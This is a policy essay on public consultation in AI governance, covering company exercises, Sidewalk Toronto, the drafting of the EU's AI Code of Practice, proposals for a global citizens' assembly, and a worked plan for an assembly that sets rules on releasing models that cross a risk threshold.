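The companies have a better defense than critics sometimes admit. Participants' views did change Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which is more than many governments can show for their consultations. The European Commission, for example, identified no specific action in response to several of the virtual worlds panel's demands for new laws. The companies also developed a working method for turning public preferences into instructions that a model can learn from, which governments lacked. No ministry could have tested this method on its own, because it would have needed a model and engineers who could train it.

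The companies have been fairly open about the weaknesses, too. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement of its results, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists the company's subjective decisions, from choosing participants to merging statements, and calls one of them "likely a mistake". OpenAI warned that a process with so many automated steps might not offer enough legitimacy. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out these passages and the finding that 15% of Americans trust companies like it.

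This is a good answer to the charge that the exercises were empty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about control. The disability principle was popular, cheap and unlikely to upset any customer, so a company that cared only about its image would have adopted it as readily as a sincere one. Better evidence would be a change that cost the company money or delayed a product it wanted to release. A company could make such evidence possible by naming, before it collects answers, a planned feature it will drop if participants reject it.

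### Sidewalk Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had earlier spent far more on consultation and still failed to win trust. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency set up by the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments, chose the company to plan a new district on a 12-acre site called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs committed US$50 million to the planning phase, which included public consultation. It held large public meetings and a residents' panel to ask about streets, housing, public space and the use of data, and said it had consulted more than 21,000 people in Toronto by mid-2019.

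Sidewalk Labs was chosen before these discussions began. Residents could discuss how a district it designed should handle data from its street sensors, but not whether they wanted that kind of firm to design one.

Two advisers resigned in October 2018. Saadia Muzaffar, a technology entrepreneur, left Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel and accused the agency of apathy about the public's loss of trust. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario whom Sidewalk Labs had hired, wanted every sensor to remove identifying details at the moment of collection. She quit after learning that the company would not guarantee that other firms collecting data in the district would do this. Both had joined to make the project more trustworthy, so their departures probably did more damage than criticism from longtime opponents.

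In February 2019 the *Toronto Star* reported, based on leaked documents, that Sidewalk Labs hoped to develop a much larger part of the waterfront and take a share of the resulting property taxes. So people who had spent evenings discussing street design learned from a newspaper what the company wanted in return. Sidewalk Labs published its full plan that June. It was more than 1,500 pages long and covered 190 acres.

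Waterfront Toronto used its power to refuse in October 2019, when it held Sidewalk Labs to the original 12 acres and made it drop a proposal for a new body to oversee the district's data. Governments would do that instead. The company withdrew in May 2020, saying that economic uncertainty during the pandemic had made the project unviable. Opponents claimed a victory. The smaller site had made the project less attractive, but nobody can separate the opponents' influence from the pandemic's.

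In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs could run the meetings and write the plan, but it needed a public agency's approval to build anything, which gave residents some protection. Participants in the exercises run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had no such protection, because the companies could disregard what they said without anyone's approval.

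## Planning public input on a frontier AI rule

Unlike a waterfront, frontier AI models may have changed by the time a public panel discussing them reports. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists the pace of change among the problems it calls unprecedented, along with commercial and geopolitical rivalry and companies' ability to choose a country with weaker rules. According to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. A rule about named models could be obsolete before a panel finished writing it, so the rule has to refer to what a model can do.

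Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish, whereas the Bay Area agencies could post every letter they received. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, posing as attackers, tested four leading chatbots and, in under 12 hours each time, obtained usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. The plans are the best proof of that finding, but nobody should put them online.

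Independent experts are hard to find. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, or can test its models only while the developer lets them. Excluding everyone with such a tie would leave a panel with few well-informed witnesses.

Finally, the people affected live in every country. The Bay Area agencies knew which nine counties to invite. But a model released in California can harm someone in Kenya who has no vote in Washington or Brussels, where the rules are likely to be written.

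### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU has already consulted widely on rules for the most capable models. Its AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models broad duties, such as assessing severe risks, and left the details to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. More than 1,000 participants commented, including AI companies, smaller firms, academics and civil society organisations, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These participants had applied to take part, and the process included no panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. *Third Draft of the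 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The experts published the second draft on 19 December 2024, a month after the meetings on the first. They wrote in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the "short timeframe" had led them to concentrate on clarifications and details. Participants had until 15 January to comment, over the Christmas holidays. Despite this fast schedule, the Code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted, and came out on 10 July.

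Most of the anger concerned the third draft, from March 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, compares it with the second draft, which had included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks developers must assess. Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked the experts to make assessing this risk optional, and the experts did. The experts also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

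The two groups blamed unequal access. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes organisers had promised. In their own meetings, these organisations could submit questions in advance, vote for one another's questions and react with emojis, but they could not unmute themselves. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

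Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few American companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the European Commission.

The Commission denied favouring anyone, and its spokesperson said that everyone had "the same opportunity to engage" through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the experts' own description of the process, which lists "provider workshops" as a key feature. Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. This was true in the plenaries, but developers could also speak to the chairs without the other participants present.

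The evidence of unequal access is strong. It is less certain whether that access changed the text, because companies also sent written comments, the US government was pressing the Commission to loosen the rules, and the experts may have found some of the arguments convincing. Companies also had leverage outside the workshops, because the Commission wanted their signatures and a threat not to sign could carry some weight even if few people heard it.

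The companies didn't get everything they wanted. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies had resisted external evaluation, but the final Code requires independent outside evaluators (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Meta refused to sign. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, said that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

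The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help run the process. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code, and in a separate complaint, campaigners asked the European Ombudsman to look at both consultancies' commercial interests (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem. The ties matter because, according to the investigation's sources, the contractors reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. The Commission could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing every comment next to the contractors' summary.

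Influence over the drafting was especially valuable because the text is hard to correct afterwards. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse developers from some energy reporting that the Act requires, the Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed.

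Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the drafting process transparent and inclusive, but asks the EU to publish a report on its difficulties, including which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies. The experts drafting the code needed to talk to developers, who know things about their models that nobody else does, but they could have published the minutes within a week, with secrets removed, and shown every participant each draft on the same day.

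### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The Code covers models that companies want to sell in Europe, but it can't stop companies and governments from racing one another. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) explained that no company can credibly slow down alone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise.

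Eleven days later, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that even this agreement would not end the race. They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, if everyone stays at their post. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after a hare.

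Some doubt about a rival can be enough to make a company race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gets 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while the rival races. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if p is above 75%. If it has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the result by racing, it must be about 93% sure of each (0.93^4 ≈ 0.75).

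Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance more than force. Assurance requires a way to verify what each rival is doing and a witness every side believes. Evaluators can verify this, but a company's rivals have little reason to believe evaluators the company brought in. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an independent citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

The argument depends on the rivals preferring a shared slowdown. Suppose racing while the other side waits is worth 5 instead of 3. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and proof that the rival has stopped makes racing more tempting. President Trump seemed to see it this way when he rejected a slowdown that September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too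 Fast*).

Landemore and Tang answer that taking the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. With these numbers, if ruin is worth 0 and racing ahead carries more than a 20% chance of it, racing ahead is worth less than 4 on average and the game is a stag hunt again. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the models are. An assembly can judge how much danger people should accept, but it needs specialists to estimate that danger.

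An assembly would also have to rely on evaluators to know whether a company has slowed down. It could contribute more by setting the thresholds and approving the evaluators, which would take both decisions away from the companies.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore names the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly on AI and proposes a process with three stages. First, AI companies would put questions to hundreds of millions of users through their chatbots and produce a draft statement within months. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global one that could confirm, amend or replace the earlier texts.

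This plan gives people something to use if time runs out, but the companies would control the first stage. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models often hold more extreme values than people do, and wants the UN to ensure that the companies don't end up owning the process. But the UN depends on member states for money, and a government could stop organisers from drawing names in its territory. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to speak, and a secret ballot would protect only their votes.

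**Why would American or Chinese leaders listen?** Public opinion gives American leaders one reason. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Trump already faced that pressure and resisted it. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead talks with China, had also "poured cold water" on the idea. China's leaders face no competitive national election, so they have even less reason to fear ignoring an assembly.

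Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power. That penalty might influence a country that needs chips, but it would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

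Ireland's abortion assembly suggests a more realistic route. It let politicians share responsibility for a change they already accepted. A global assembly could do the same for leaders who want to slow AI development but fear looking weak, though it probably couldn't persuade leaders who want to race. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Negotiators might welcome an assembly's advice on how much risk is acceptable, since neither side would have written it.

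**How would members see secret evidence?**

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the US government's unique strengths. No government is likely to show that intelligence to a hundred members of the public, most of them foreigners. But they wouldn't need to see it if an American and a Chinese evaluator had both inspected the same models and signed the same statement. If the evaluators disagreed, the participants would at least know what to ask about.

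### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Other campaigners want to add public deliberation to talks that governments already hold. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, then sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

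A campaign of coordinated local discussions is less ambitious than a new global body and easier to start. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one version, in which partners in many places hold discussions following a common plan, a global report combines the results, and each partner also presses for change locally. The local work would be useful even if diplomats ignored the report. But no government has to answer the report, so the most valuable thing the campaign could win is a promise from the UN forum to reply by a fixed date.

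The campaign's supporters include Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the European and Belgian technology panels. Such firms have useful experience, but they also stand to gain work if the campaign succeeds. Open competition for contracts would reduce that concern.

### A worked example: releasing a model that fails a test

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) leaves developers to make one of the most important decisions about a model, which is whether its risks are acceptable. Under Commitment 4, a developer sets its own criteria, judges whether its model meets them and decides whether to go ahead. The following example is a plan for asking the public whether someone else should make that decision. It is set in an imaginary country whose parliament is considering a bill on AI testing.

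Suppose the bill's threshold is that a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Criminals could use such a model to attack hospitals, and hospitals could use it to find their weaknesses first. The committee handling the bill asks an assembly:

*Outside evaluators find that a new AI model crosses the risk threshold. What, if anything, should the law do about its release? Should anyone be able to grant an exception and, if so, who and on what conditions?*

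The words "if anything" allow members to reject the rule, an option that the European panel on virtual worlds lacked. The committee publishes the limits with the invitation:

| Matter | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers may release a model that crosses the threshold | Open | Parliament has not voted on the bill |
| Who may grant an exception, on what grounds and for how long | Open | The bill leaves this clause blank |
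| What happens if the evaluators miss their deadline | Open | A weak default could defeat the rule |
| Whether companies should build such models at all | Open as advice | The bill covers only release, but the committee will reply |
| The technical tests behind the threshold | Closed | Specialists must update them as models change |
| Releases in other countries | Closed | The law does not apply there |

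The third row comes from a weakness in an American proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government evaluator in that proposal could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the evaluator did not finish in time. An underfunded evaluator would therefore not prevent any releases.

| Feature | Choice | Evidence behind it |
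|---|---|---|
| Convener | A parliamentary committee with members from all parties | OpenMedia objected to placing Canada's AI regulator in a ministry that promotes AI investment |
| Size | 150 people chosen by lot | On an evenly divided question, a random group this size is off by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, against about half the time for 50 people |
| Quotas | Age, sex, region, education, trust in government and opinion of AI | Luxembourg's climate assembly had too many people who were satisfied with the government |
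| Length | Ten days over five weekends | Members in Geraldton said they learned how to do the work around the fourth week |
| Facilitation | An outside firm, with its contract and script online | Opinion Leader's critics found misleading slides only once the British meetings had begun |
| Power | Advice, then a recorded vote in parliament | Survey respondents slightly preferred advisory panels to binding ones, and voters can remove legislators |

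Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had a budget of about £520,000 for 110 members and six weekends. France's climate convention cost about €5.4 million for 150 members and seven three-day sessions. That is roughly €460 per member per day in the UK and €1,700 in France. At those rates, this assembly would cost between €0.7 million and €2.6 million, not counting inflation, secure rooms and the evaluators' time. The committee should budget near the top of the range because it will need lawyers, as the French convention did, to help members write proposals that people can later compare with the law.

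**Witnesses.** An oversight group chooses half of the witnesses. The group includes developers, people who want stricter rules, people who want no rules, and academics. Members choose the other half after the first weekend, because the Belgian panel showed how much organisers can change by picking late speakers. Each witness declares any money or model access received from a frontier developer in the past five years, and witnesses with such ties get at most half of the speaking time. The writers of the briefing should have no financial interest in a developer, which is achievable because the EU applied that standard to the 13 experts who wrote its Code.

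The evaluators need similar protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing an institution that can handle classified research with one that specialises in civil rights. Multi-year agreements would also commit companies to provide both funding and model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

Members have to know how much harm a model could do, how sure the evaluators are and who would benefit from its release, but they don't need instructions for an attack. The evaluators therefore write a public summary of each test, and three people with security clearance read the full secret file. The developers choose one, their critics choose another, and the third is a retired judge. Each says publicly whether the summary is fair.

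British courts use a similar arrangement, in which security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. The readers couldn't tell members exactly what worried them, which is also the main weakness of the British system. Members can therefore vote that they have not seen enough to decide, and the report must state how many voted this way.

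The briefing sets out five answers to the question of who may grant exceptions, and members may add more. A minister can act quickly and answers to voters, but is exposed to lobbying. A testing agency has the expertise, but may depend on developers for access. A court is more independent, but is slow and has limited technical knowledge. Parliament has the strongest democratic claim to decide, but can't openly debate secret evidence. If nobody may grant an exception, hospitals can't use the model to defend themselves. Members might combine these answers, for example by letting the agency approve a 90-day release to hospitals and requiring a court to approve anything longer.

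Members rank the five answers because, if each cast a single vote, an answer could win with only 31 of the 150 votes. The assembly sets the rules but does not decide individual requests, which might come with only a week's notice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly assigns questions of acceptable risk to an assembly and urgent technical diagnosis to others.

The committee fixes the dates before sending any invitations:

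| Week | What happens | What the committee publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announcement | The table of limits, the budget, the contract, the quotas, and the date and signatory of the reply |
| 1–9 | 20,000 invitations and a public draw | The letter, and the numbers invited, accepted and chosen |
| 6 | Draft briefing | The draft, then a final version with any objections that remain |
| 10–20 | Five weekends | Slides and answers to members' questions, within three days |
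| 21 | Report | The members' own text, every vote count and any minority statement |
| 23 | Record | All comments with their labels, except those that would identify someone or help an attacker |
| 33 | Reply | An answer to each recommendation, with reasons |
| 46 | Parliament votes | How each legislator voted |
| 98 | Check | What has happened to each promise, according to an auditor and former members |

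If 3% of the people invited accept, there will be 600 volunteers for 150 seats, enough to fill the quotas. The report comes out 25 weeks before parliament votes. In California, by contrast, the governor signed new worker protections 13 days before the state published its report on AI and work.

The assembly could start sooner if the committee recruited by text message. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent advertisements made with AI, then chose 447 people to discuss the problem in groups of ten, according to Tang. This method suits a narrow, urgent question. The committee could send texts as well as letters, but it should keep all five weekends, since its members have much more to learn than Taiwan's participants did.

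Seven and a half months from announcement to reply is still a long time in AI, so Parliament could pass a temporary rule that expires in week 52. The committee would list that rule as closed. On the last weekend, the evaluators would tell members what had changed since the first weekend. If the evaluators later reported that the threshold no longer captured the danger, the committee could recall 30 former members, chosen by lot, for another weekend.

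The design does little for people in other countries. The committee could hear witnesses from abroad and offer its question and briefing to organisers elsewhere, then publish their panels' answers alongside its own. If a panel in Nairobi rejected an exception that the national assembly had accepted, parliament would know that when it voted.

### When to stop and when to leave

Participants in the EU's Code had to decide whether to stay in a process they distrusted. Reporters Without Borders left. Others feared that the text would be weaker if they left, although one of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, "they get to rubber stamp it". A list of warning signs written before the process begins makes this decision easier.

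| Stage | The organiser should stop if | A participant should consider leaving if |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The government has already promised developers an answer | Nobody may recommend "don't release it" |
| Convener | All the critics have left the oversight group | The facilitator won't disclose its other work for the convener or the developers |
| Recruitment | There are too few volunteers to fill the quotas | Organisers replace members without using the published list of substitutes |
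| Evidence | The cleared readers call a summary misleading and nobody corrects it | Developers see drafts, or hold meetings with the organisers, that members can't find out about |
| Record | Officials have rewritten the members' text | The record leaves out an objection even after the person who made it asks for a correction |
| Power | Parliament cancels the promised vote or holds it early | Organisers withdraw the right to call witnesses or record dissent |
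| Reply | The previous panel is still waiting for its answer | The date passes without a reply or a new date |

An organiser who stops should publish the reason and what would have to change for the work to resume. Most of these faults are easier to fix in week 6 than after the report is out.

A participant with a complaint should first put it in writing and allow a few days for an answer, since some faults are honest mistakes. If the answer is inadequate, leaving as a group with a public statement is more effective than quietly staying away. When distrustful members quietly stop coming, those who remain are more trusting on average, and the final vote may suggest more agreement than the full assembly had.
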